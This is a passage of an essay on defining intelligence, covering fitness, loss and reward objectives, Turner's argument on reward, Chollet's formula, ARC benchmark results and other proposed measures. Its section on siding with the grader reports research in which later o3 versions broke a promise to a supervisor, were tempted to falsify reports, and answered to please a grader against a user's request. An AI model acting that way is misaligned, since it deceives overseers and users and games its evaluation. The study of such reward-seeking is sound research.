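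A more plausible definition of intelligence is whatever ability natural selection favoured because it helped our ancestors to solve problems. An inventor without children still has that ability, just as his heart still has the function of pumping blood. But this definition identifies the ability by its role in solving problems, and uses fitness only to explain why we have it. Similarly, William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood without knowing about natural selection, more than two centuries before Darwin published the theory.

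## Do minds pursue the function that shaped them?

A couple who want no children may compare methods of contraception, choose one carefully and use it well for thirty years. Their planning achieves their own goal but lowers their biological fitness, because a careless couple would probably have had a child or two.

Defining intelligence by loss or fitness assumes that the function that shaped a mind also describes what the mind is good at. This is most plausible if the mind pursues that function. In the Legg–Hutter measure, for example, the agent always tries to collect the same reward that determines its score. If a mind pursues something else, a low score may reflect only its different aims, not a lack of intelligence.

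### Desires instead of fitness

Tooby and Cosmides (1992) wrote in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers," a passage that Gwern quotes. An adaptation is a trait that evolved by natural selection because it helped an organism's ancestors reproduce. Symons (1990) points out in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that calling a trait an adaptation is therefore a claim about the past.

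Adaptations don't always help in the present. Tooby and Cosmides argue in *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) that, chance aside, organisms behave adaptively only where present conditions resemble past ones in the ways that matter to their adaptations. A liking for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit and now leads us to sweets. Sexual desire usually led to children until people had reliable contraception.

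Selection could not easily have built an animal that learned to pursue fitness directly. Such an animal would have to work out which of its actions led to more descendants, most of whom it would never see. Gwern compares this to running a business in which the only feedback on years of work and millions of decisions is whether the company goes bankrupt.

Hunger and pain give much quicker feedback than reproduction does. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) note that animals have many such innate rewards, including food, water, sexual contact and company, but that reproduction itself is not one of them. Even salt intake depends on several signals, from taste receptors, the gut and the concentration of the blood.

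A chess program pursues a win by carrying out instructions that compare moves by how likely they are to lead to one, so it still plays to win in an unfamiliar position. Humans carry out their adaptations, but they don't pursue fitness in the same way, because their desires don't compare actions by the expected number of descendants. A man who pursued fitness directly would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him. Many people do want children, but adopting a child can satisfy that desire, so it isn't a desire for fitness.

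### Is evolution a good model for machine training?

If people don't pursue fitness, trained machines may not pursue their loss or reward. The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks human evolution is no evidence for this. His *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is mainly a reply to people who expect AI systems to suddenly become more capable and escape human control, as humans supposedly escaped evolution's.

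Pope argues that evolution works on two levels. A brain learns throughout an animal's life, and most of what it learned is lost when the animal dies. If a brain makes two updates a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. Evolution never corrects a brain while it is learning the wrong thing, and the brain's own rewards and prediction errors don't measure fitness, so it is not surprising that people's values differ from fitness. In machine training, by contrast, the loss engineers chose adjusts the network itself at every step.

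Pope also argues that ancient and modern people are more like two separate training runs than like one machine trained in one environment and then used in another, because each child's brain learns afresh from the modern world. He compares drawing lessons about AI from evolution to drawing lessons about cars from a company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps.

These large differences make evolution a poor basis for predicting how a particular machine will turn out, but evolution can still refute a general rule. Mercury refutes the claim that all metals are solid at room temperature, however little it resembles iron. In the same way, if selecting for fitness didn't produce minds that pursue fitness, then selecting for something doesn't always produce minds that pursue it. The AI researcher Alex Turner uses evolution this way in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022).

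Pope thinks learning within a human lifetime is a better comparison, though he doesn't claim it is very informative. This comparison gives a mixed answer. Turner argues that most people avoid addictive drugs because they care about things like their dogs, which drug use would make them neglect. But he also suspects that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza over the pizza itself if they could have only one.

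### What reward does during training

Turner's essay is the best-known statement of the view that reward need not become a trained agent's goal. He credits an earlier essay, *Utility ≠ Reward*, with the observation that reward can shape an agent without the agent aiming at it. Turner adds that in training, reward isn't a description of a goal at all. In the simplest methods, it is a number that determines how strongly to reinforce an action:

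change to the network = step size × reward × direction that makes the chosen action more likely

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. At that moment the robot is processing images of rubbish and moving its arm, so training strengthens the connection between the two. The training rule doesn't give the robot the idea of reward. If the robot later found out what the button does, it would have no obvious reason to press it. Pressing it might even make the robot stop caring about rubbish, which would be a bad result by its present standards.

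Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies reward. In one well-known experiment, an agent earned reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. Imagine three agents, one that seeks the coin, one that runs right and one that does whatever it believes earns reward. If the third is well informed, the agents would earn the following rewards:

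| Agent | Coin on right, reward for coin | Coin on left, reward for coin | Coin on left, reward for reaching right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeks coin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Runs right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Seeks reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three agents get full marks in training (the first column), so we can't tell from the reward which one the training has produced. *Two notions of a goal* describes the underlying ambiguity in the word "goal", which can mean a state that an agent aims for or a metric that measures its success.

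Some agents do pursue reward, and Turner accepts that AIXI is one of them. His essay is about methods that adjust behaviour directly, whereas AIXI calculates expected reward. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. Turner also allowed that training might produce a reward-seeker, because thoughts about reward might be useful in every task, unlike thoughts about rubbish, which are useful in only one. He added that he had not yet analysed what happens when the agent starts as a language model.

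### Siding with the grader

A language model has learned about rewards and grading from text before reinforcement learning begins, so this training can strengthen thoughts about them from the start. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI tested whether this happens in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They studied four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. An automated grader scores the model's answers, and the researchers call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

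The researchers couldn't just tell a model what its grader wanted, because it might not believe them or might recognise a test. Instead they trained it further on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents that described the grader's preferences as fact. But a model that learns that graders like single quotation marks in computer code might start using them because it assumes that users like them too. The researchers therefore made the documents say that someone else, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wanted double quotation marks. They trained a second copy with the preferences swapped and compared the two:

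grader gap = rate of single quotes if the grader wants them and users don't − rate if users want them and the grader doesn't

A model that sides with the grader has a positive gap. Højmark and colleagues measured three matters of coding style on 14 sets of tasks, using 36 retrained copies of each version of o3. On average, the gap in the grader's favour grew over the training run. Results changed much less for conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership. This makes it less likely that later versions were simply better at absorbing documents.

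They then tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use an editing tool it needed to finish its task.

| Version | Broke promise, believing grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, believing grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

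To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each copy was pleasing, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing copy slightly favoured the grader. In o3, the gap clearly grew on two of the four main sets of coding tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two. All the o3 evidence comes from a single training run, and they stress that a model may seek reward in some situations but not in others.

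These results show that more training on reward can move a model towards making reward its goal. They don't refute the claim that this need not happen, since the early version cared much less about the grader. Turner defines a reward optimiser more strictly, as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. In the promise test, the model could please the grader by finishing the task, so it didn't face that choice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of the same study, gives an example that comes closer to posing it. A user asked for a random odd number, but stray text indicated that a grader would reward even ones, and the model answered 4. The researchers picked this example for its clarity, so it doesn't show how common such behaviour is.

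Even a reward-seeking model pursues only what it believes will earn reward. The model followed the documents about quotation marks even though they were fiction. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that other motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible. A model's training score therefore doesn't show whether it aims to do the task, to please the grader or to achieve something else that happened to coincide with both.

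### Is reward enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This claim is easy to mistake for a definition of intelligence. To reduce its hunger, for example, a squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals about the location. Almost any reward might lead to such abilities. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collected might end up studying the tides, inventing tools and founding a company.

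Silver and colleagues offer a hypothesis about what can produce intelligence. They say that general intelligence may be defined as the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts, and argue that pursuing one reward in a rich enough world could produce it. Their examples count against defining intelligence by reward. If collecting nuts and collecting pebbles would both produce memory and planning, then memory and planning are not the same thing as success at either task. The world also has to be demanding, because an agent with a lever that dispensed unlimited pebbles could collect huge numbers of them without learning anything about tides.

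"Reward is enough" treats reproductive success as one possible reward among others. It suggests that the pursuit of fitness may explain the brain a baby is born with, while learning from internal rewards explains how that brain becomes an adult's. Together, fitness and internal rewards would then explain where intelligence comes from, but would still leave open what intelligence is.

The main criticism, from Vamplew and colleagues, is that a single number can't represent several conflicting needs. Suppose an animal can live in an orchard with 10 units of food and no water, by a river with 10 units of water and no food, or in a meadow with 4 of each. If its reward is a weighted sum with weight w on food and 1 − w on water, then

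orchard = 10w, river = 10(1 − w), meadow = 4

For any choice of w, either the orchard or the river scores at least 5, so the meadow never ranks first, even though it is the only place where the animal would survive.

The weighted sum causes this problem, and another formula for a single reward can avoid it. If the reward is the smaller of the two amounts, the meadow scores 4 and the others score 0. Vamplew and colleagues are right that no single number can represent a need that takes absolute priority over another, but such priorities violate one of the axioms that Bowling and colleagues require. Vamplew and colleagues make a better point about learning. An animal that remembers only a total for each place will struggle when it suddenly needs more water, while one that remembers food and water separately can adjust at once.

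Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticizes another example from Silver and colleagues, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. They expect it to learn to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov answers that it could instead get rid of the utensils, the pets and the family. This is a serious objection to building such a robot, and it shows that a reward doesn't determine which abilities will develop. But a robot that could outwit a family would probably be quite intelligent, so this is a weaker objection to the hypothesis.

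### Choosing one's own objectives

In all these examples, someone or something other than the agent supplies the reward. Gershman suggests that an important part of human-like intelligence is the ability to make new objectives. Bruce Masters, for instance, set a world record by visiting 46,495 pubs, a goal that neither natural selection nor a teacher had given him.

Gershman's "subjective function" is a rule for choosing goals that depends on the agent's own state. The same rule can therefore recommend different goals to two agents in the same place. His main example uses prediction error, the difference between how well things go and how well the agent expected them to go:

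prediction error = reward now + γ × estimated value of next state − estimated value of present state

Here γ is the discount factor. The agent chooses the goal with the highest expected total of future prediction errors, counting later ones for less. In this sum, each later estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the estimates stay fixed in the meantime, what remains is

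expected prediction error = value of pursuing the goal − agent's present estimate of that value

Suppose an agent in a maze has three possible goals:

| Goal | Value | Agent's estimate | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a familiar route | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Find a new route | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Walk through a wall | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gershman's agent looks for the new route, whereas an agent that maximised value would repeat the familiar one forever. Once Gershman's agent has mastered the new route, its estimate rises to 0.8, the expected error falls to zero, and it needs another goal. It can't avoid this by declaring everything rewarding, because it would then expect those rewards and get no pleasant surprises.

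The agent would need to predict where its own estimates are too low, which is difficult because an agent that knew this could correct them. It might learn from experience that certain kinds of goal tend to turn out better than expected. Gershman says he has not yet fully worked out a practical algorithm.

He finds some support in research on play. When experimenters asked four- and five-year-olds to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach. When the experimenters invited them to make a game of it, the children tended to jump for the high ones. This fits the idea that children choose goals they can learn from, though they may just enjoy jumping.

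If Gershman is right, a score on one given objective leaves out part of intelligence. A chess program can play perfectly and never take up another game. But he concedes that we can always redescribe an agent that chooses its own goals as one with a single fixed objective, by counting its memories, expectations and current goal as part of its situation. Instead of saying that a woman wanted to win at chess and then wanted to learn Go, we can say she always had one objective, which rewards chess in some states of mind and Go in others. Gershman defends describing agents as choosing their own goals because it makes their calculations easier and fits human psychology better, not because the other description is false.

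### Everything maximises something

The same trick works for things with no goals at all, such as the coin in Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky. Take any system and define its reward as follows:

reward = 1 if the system does what it actually does in that situation, and 0 if it does anything else

If having an objective only means behaving in a way that maximises some function, everything has one. A stone that lies still for a thousand steps scores 1,000 out of 1,000 on a function that awards a point for each step it lies still, and a chess player who resigns every game on the first move gets a perfect score on a function that rewards resigning immediately. Having an objective in this sense therefore can't distinguish an intelligent system from a stone.

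Critics of *Reward is enough* suspect it is similarly empty. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says its only support is that it fits solutions we already know. Glukhov gives the example of inventors, who on average may earn little or nothing from their inventions. One can count a sense of calling and personal fulfilment among their rewards until the total is positive, but then it is no longer clear what they are maximising.

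Silver and colleagues admit that one can always choose a reward to produce a given behaviour. They say their claim is much stronger: intelligence would arise from rewards nobody had chosen for that purpose. This makes the hypothesis testable, since an experimenter could reward an agent only for collecting pebbles in a complex world and find that it never learned to plan.

The axioms of rational choice don't remove the problem either. Suppose a man swaps a banana for an apple, the apple for a cherry and the cherry for a banana, paying a penny each time. His preferences seem circular, which the axioms forbid. But we can also say that what he wants depends on what he is holding, and then every swap gives him what he wants.

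Someone who defines intelligence by loss or fitness can keep the definition from being trivial by fixing the function in advance. A stone predicts no text and leaves no descendants, so it scores badly on both measures. But then a couple's successful use of contraception counts against their intelligence. If each mind is instead scored on whatever it pursues, the couple do well, but so does the stone unless something limits which functions count.

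In his answer about the coin, Yudkowsky requires an objective to help predict new behaviour. We can also require it to be much simpler than the behaviour it explains. "Reduce hunger" is far shorter than a list of a squirrel's movements, and it predicts that the squirrel will look for another route if someone blocks its usual one. Højmark and colleagues used a test of this kind when they changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed to match. The stone's reward fails the test because it is only a record of what the stone did. But a thermostat passes, since "keep the room at 20 degrees" correctly predicts that the heating will come on when someone opens a window in winter.

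## What would have to be added to make the definition strong enough?

A thermostat achieves its simple objective well, but it can't learn to do anything else. An engineer would have to redesign it to make it control humidity as well. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks definitions based on success leave out this ability to learn. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills.

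### Counting practice against the learner

Chollet's concern is that developers can buy skill. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a system can do well at almost any fixed task and still be helpless at a new one. He therefore divides what a learner achieves by what it started with and what it had to practise on. Apart from some averaging over possible courses of training, his formula is

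I = average over tasks of w × GD / (P + E)

- w is the value of reaching a chosen level of skill at the task.
- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the share of a full solution that the best solution to the practice examples leaves out. It is 0 if the test only repeats the practice, so memorising earns nothing.
- P, for priors, is the share of the solution that the learner had before it started.
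- E, for experience, is the useful new information that the learner meets in practice, as a proportion of the full solution. If the learner misses something and has to meet it again, it counts twice.

Suppose Anna and Ben learn a card game and end up equally good at it. Their skill is 1, the generalisation difficulty is 0.5, and each of them already knew a fifth of what the game requires. Anna takes everything in the first time, so her experience is 0.8. Ben needs every lesson three times, so his experience is 2.4.

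Anna: 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5

Ben: 0.5 / (0.2 + 2.4) = 0.19

A test of skill would give them the same score, but by Chollet's definition Anna is more than twice as intelligent. The definition therefore gives a low score to systems that reach a low loss only after an enormous amount of training. It also gives Deep Blue a low score, because Deep Blue can't acquire any skill beyond the one it came with.

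The formula handles built-in knowledge less well. A program that starts with the complete solution has a P of 1 and an E of 0, so it scores 0.5, the same as Anna, although it has learned nothing. Block's lookup machine, which stores a sensible reply to everything, would therefore do as well as the best learner. Chollet's tests use secret tasks that programmers can't prepare for, but the formula doesn't include this precaution, and a complete table would pass those tests too.

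Chen points out that people learn at different speeds at different stages. Suppose one student reaches 90 percent on a test after 10 hours and 99 percent after 40, while another reaches 90 percent after 20 hours and 99 percent after 25. The first student is the more efficient learner if the goal is 90 percent, but the second is more efficient if the goal is 99 percent. Chollet's formula avoids this ambiguity by fixing the level of skill in advance, but someone still has to choose that level, the tasks, and the value of each task.

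Chen also thinks the definition departs from ordinary use because children learn faster than adults, so intelligence would decline with age. This is less of a problem than he suggests, because psychologists already distinguish accumulated knowledge from the ability to reason about new problems, and this ability does tend to decline during adulthood. Chen is also wrong that the definition assumes unlimited data, since the formula lowers a learner's score for using more data.

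Chollet still needs an objective for every task, because a score is needed to tell when a learner has reached the required skill. But a good score is no longer enough. His formula also depends on the lengths of the shortest possible programs, as the Legg–Hutter measure does, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

### Where the ARC tests stand

Chollet designed a series of puzzles called ARC-AGI to estimate intelligence in his sense. Each puzzle in the first version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as mirroring it, and then apply the rule to a new grid. Pfister and Jud (2025) report in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* that the best program in 2020 solved 21 percent of the secret puzzles. OpenAI's o3 later solved 87.5 percent of a similar set, at an estimated computing cost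 of $346,000. Chollet's formula doesn't count computing power, so by that formula the expense would not make o3 any less intelligent.

Pfister and Jud argue that o3 succeeded on the puzzles by trying vast numbers of combinations of basic operations. This is possible because a program can check a possible rule against the example pairs before it answers. But a surgeon can't try a thousand procedures on a patient and keep the best. Pfister and Jud propose that an agent is more intelligent the more efficiently it achieves diverse goals in diverse worlds with little knowledge. This brings back the wide range of environments in Legg and Hutter's definition.

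Specialists can also do well on the puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters that learned from ARC data alone, in about four hours on a single chip. It solved about 76 percent of the first version's public puzzles but about 17 percent of the puzzles in the harder second version.

Other systems have since mastered the second version. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24.03 percent in 2025 to 91.25 percent in 2026. According to the winners' press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), their system used open-source AI and had no internet access.

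The third version, released in March 2026, makes trial and error expensive. It puts the player in a simple game without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. People who had never seen the games solved all 135 of them, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score on each level compares the AI with the second-best of ten first-time human players:

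score = (human's actions / AI's actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that needs 40 actions where the person needed 20 therefore gets 25 percent. Every leading model scored below 1 percent at launch. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal gives these scores for December:

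| Model | Standard set-up | Set-up that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also preserves its reasoning from one move to the next. The difference was already large in July, when the official set-up discarded all of a model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes Chollet, who accepts such settings if they are available to every user and were not made for the test. This is reasonable,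 since a test of how fast a person learns would not erase their memory after every move.

These results are strong evidence that machines can now learn some unfamiliar games in as few moves as people. The forum post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* predicted that newer models would barely improve at unfamiliar games at least as complex as chess. ARC's games are probably simpler than chess, but a rise from under 1 percent to 81 percent in nine months makes the prediction look doubtful.

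However, the ARC score measures only performance during the game, whereas Chollet's formula also accounts for the player's prior knowledge and experience. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC's third version became public, and in July the model almost quadrupled the record, to 30.2 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less on a private set of puzzle games, and did worse than its predecessor when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. If Anthropic trained it on similar games, that would lower its intelligence by Chollet's formula but leave its ARC score unchanged. People also have years of experience that helps them play the games, and nobody has measured their experience and a model's on the same scale.

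The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027, which will require players to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

### Better than blind search

An amoeba can't take Chollet's tests, but it can find food. Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, propose a measure that would apply to amoebas and people alike. It compares what an organism spends on reaching a goal, in time or energy, with what a random search would spend:

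K = log₁₀(expected cost of random search / expected cost of the organism's search)

A K of 0 means the organism does no better than chance, and each additional point means it is ten times more efficient. Because K is calculated from averages, an organism gets no credit for a single lucky success. Yudkowsky's suggestion of dividing optimisation power by resources gave a blind guesser the best ratio of all, but K avoids this problem because a blind guesser scores 0.

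Their first case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that follows a chemical signal to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. An amoeba that wandered at random would spread out at a rate of 30 to 40 square micrometres a minute, so the time to cover the distance would be roughly

100² / 40 = 250 minutes to 100² / 30 = 333 minutes

or 15,000 to 20,000 seconds. The real amoeba takes about 100 seconds. It is therefore 150 to 200 times faster than chance, and its K is about 2.2 or 2.3. A different formula for random movement would halve the ratio, but K would still be about 1.9 or 2.

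The second case is a flatworm in water that contains barium chloride, which destroys most worms' heads within three days. By day 37 the worms have grown new heads that tolerate the chemical. They are unlikely to have inherited a ready-made answer, because flatworms don't normally meet barium. About 2,700 genes were more or less active in the new heads than in ordinary ones. Chis-Ciure and Levin suppose that the worm had to find the right combination of ten of them, out of 5.6 × 10²⁷ possibilities. If 100,000 stem cells each tried a new combination every 30 hours, trying them all would take 6 × 10²⁷ seconds. The worm needed 3.2 × 10⁶ seconds, so

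K = log₁₀(6 × 10²⁷ / 3.2 × 10⁶) ≈ 21

This number depends almost entirely on the assumption about ten genes. If five were enough, the same calculation would give a K of 8.6. If a million of the combinations worked instead of one, a random search would succeed about a million times sooner and K would fall by 6. Chis-Ciure and Levin consider their estimate conservative, and they stress that K is only as good as the random search used to calculate it. They are right that researchers must state their assumptions to use the formula. But the assumptions about the amoeba come from tracking real cells, while the choice of ten genes is a guess, so the two scores don't show that the worm is more intelligent than the amoeba.

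K also gives high scores to things that aren't intelligent. Suppose a marble rolls straight down a one-metre slope, and count each centimetre as a step. The marble takes 100 steps. A random walk would take about 100², or 10,000, to get as far, so the marble's K is 2, almost the same as the amoeba's. The lookup machine's K could be even higher. If one sentence in a billion were a sensible reply, and looking one up took as much work as one random guess, its K would be 9.

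Chis-Ciure and Levin respond to the marble example by following the psychologist William James, who defined intelligence as reaching the same goal by different means when circumstances change. A low wall across the slope would stop the marble, but an amoeba can often go around an obstacle. However, this definition requires testing the system in many situations, and someone must again decide which situations count and how much. It also doesn't exclude the lookup machine, because that machine has a reply ready for every change of subject.

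K also needs an objective, since there is no search without a goal. In their framework, each problem includes a function that scores the possible states, and they say that for organisms this function is often "a proxy for fitness". K therefore adds a comparison with chance to the fitness definition without replacing fitness.

### Prediction that pays

A marble doesn't foresee where it will end up. Chen thinks foresight separates intelligence from mere success, and that definitions based on reward or adaptation both leave it out. Besides the greedy child and the puzzle game, his case against reward includes a robot that is rewarded for washing dirty clothes and so dirties the clean ones. But this example shows that the reward was badly chosen, not that the robot is unintelligent. He also thinks that defining intelligence as adaptation is too broad and overlooks planning. Birds, for example,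 adapt successfully by migrating, but they do so partly by inherited instinct.

Chen is more favorable to the idea that intelligence is the ability to predict, which he finds simple and easy to test. But by that definition a weather forecasting system would be intelligent, and a man who foresees rain but leaves his umbrella at home would be as intelligent as one who takes it. Chen therefore defines intelligence as "the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from that prediction", and calls this the Extended Predictive Hypothesis.

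Chen's definition keeps both kinds of objective. Accurate prediction amounts to a low loss, and benefit is a reward or, for some organisms, a gain in fitness. But Chen requires both, whereas the either/or definition required only one. He also requires the benefit to come from the prediction. This excludes the drug-resistant bacterium, which gains its advantage without predicting anything. The definition includes the childless inventor, because Chen also counts benefits to other things a person values, such as family or country.

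Chen scores his own proposal on Carnap's four tests and concludes that it is the most satisfactory of the definitions he considers. He has some good examples for the test of similarity to ordinary use. In one, two people foresee a large olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the olive presses cheaply and makes a fortune by renting them out. They predicted equally well, but most people would call the second more intelligent.

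Other intelligent activities fit less well. An engineer who works out why a bridge collapsed is explaining the past. Chen would say she is predicting the best answer, as he does about exam questions, but then "predicting" means little more than getting things right. He also accepts that someone who predicts poorly but thinks of many possible actions can be highly intelligent, which contradicts his requirement of accurate prediction.

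His argument that the definition is exact is weak. He says it closely matches how people predict, but a close match doesn't make a definition exact. "Benefit" remains vague, and he accepts that whether an animal acts intelligently when it licks a wound depends on whether the observer believes that licking helps. He also gives no rule for combining the two parts. If one robot forecasts the weather correctly on nine days out of ten but gets only six loads of washing dry, and another forecasts correctly on seven days and gets eight loads dry, the definition doesn't rank them.

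The proposal does better on fruitfulness. Chen suggests a simulated world in which a person or a machine has to dry clothes outdoors. The experimenter asks when to hang the clothes up and when to bring them in, then measures how wet they are at the end. This would test both parts of the definition at once. But Chen objected to reward maximisation because people may play a game for fun instead of points, and they could treat the laundry simulation the same way. Asking for predictions wouldn't expose the lookup machine either, since it has stored answers for those too.

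Chen concedes that his definition is less simple than its rivals. The difference is small, and the added condition about benefiting from a prediction removes real counterexamples, so it seems worth adding. His definition fits the ordinary use of "intelligence" better than definitions based on reward or adaptation do, though he hasn't shown that it is more exact.

Chen also concludes that current AI agents are not truly intelligent, partly because they mostly react to inputs and lack what he calls spontaneous prediction, such as planning ahead. ARC Prize reports, however, that GPT-6 Astra planned its moves in unfamiliar games by turning the games into sets of logical rules. Chen's other reason is that these agents have no benefit of their own to pursue. But if a person can act intelligently for the good of their country, it is unclear why a machine can't do so for the good of its user.

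### Is one scale enough?

Chollet's formula and K both produce a single number, and Chen wants to say how much more intelligent a person is than a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, doubt that any single scale can do this. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. Requiring the use of information excludes a thicker seed coat, but the definition still depends on a huge number of goals. They argue that there is no correct way to list and weight the goals and environments. If one formula gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about equally plausible formula will give it a very different score.

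Chilson and Schwitzgebel call an intelligence strange to the extent that it works differently from ours. AI is strange because it can far surpass people at one task and fail at another that people find easy. An image classifier that recognises thousands of objects may mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't think this proves that the classifier is unintelligent, just as optical illusions don't prove that people are unintelligent. A high IQ score also doesn't show that a language model has broad abilities. People who do well on IQ tests may tend to do well at other things, but that correlation need not hold for machines.

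They are right about the weights, but a rough measure can survive some disagreement over them. Suppose we give four systems marks out of 10 for three kinds of task:

| | Conversation | Chess | Finding the way across a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Chess program | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Language model | 9 | 6 | 1 |

The person outscores the dog whatever the weights. The chess program outscores the person only if chess counts for more than 54 percent of the total, which hardly anyone would accept. But the language model outscores the person only if finding the way counts for less than 25 percent. Reasonable people could choose a weight on either side of that threshold, so a single ranking of these two would reflect the choice of weights more than the systems themselves.

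Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to accepting this. They grant that chess programs and driverless cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". They also hold that intelligence is more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments, so they should accept that people have more general intelligence than chess programs. Their argument therefore still allows some comparisons, though it counts against a precise scale that covers everything.

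Rough scales are useful for comparing similar systems. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index but is three points behind on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. The two indexes roughly agree, which is good enough for someone choosing a model, but neither would help to compare a language model with a crow.

We talk about health in much the same way. A doctor can say that a marathon runner is healthier than a patient with pneumonia without a formula that ranks someone with asthma against someone with a bad back.
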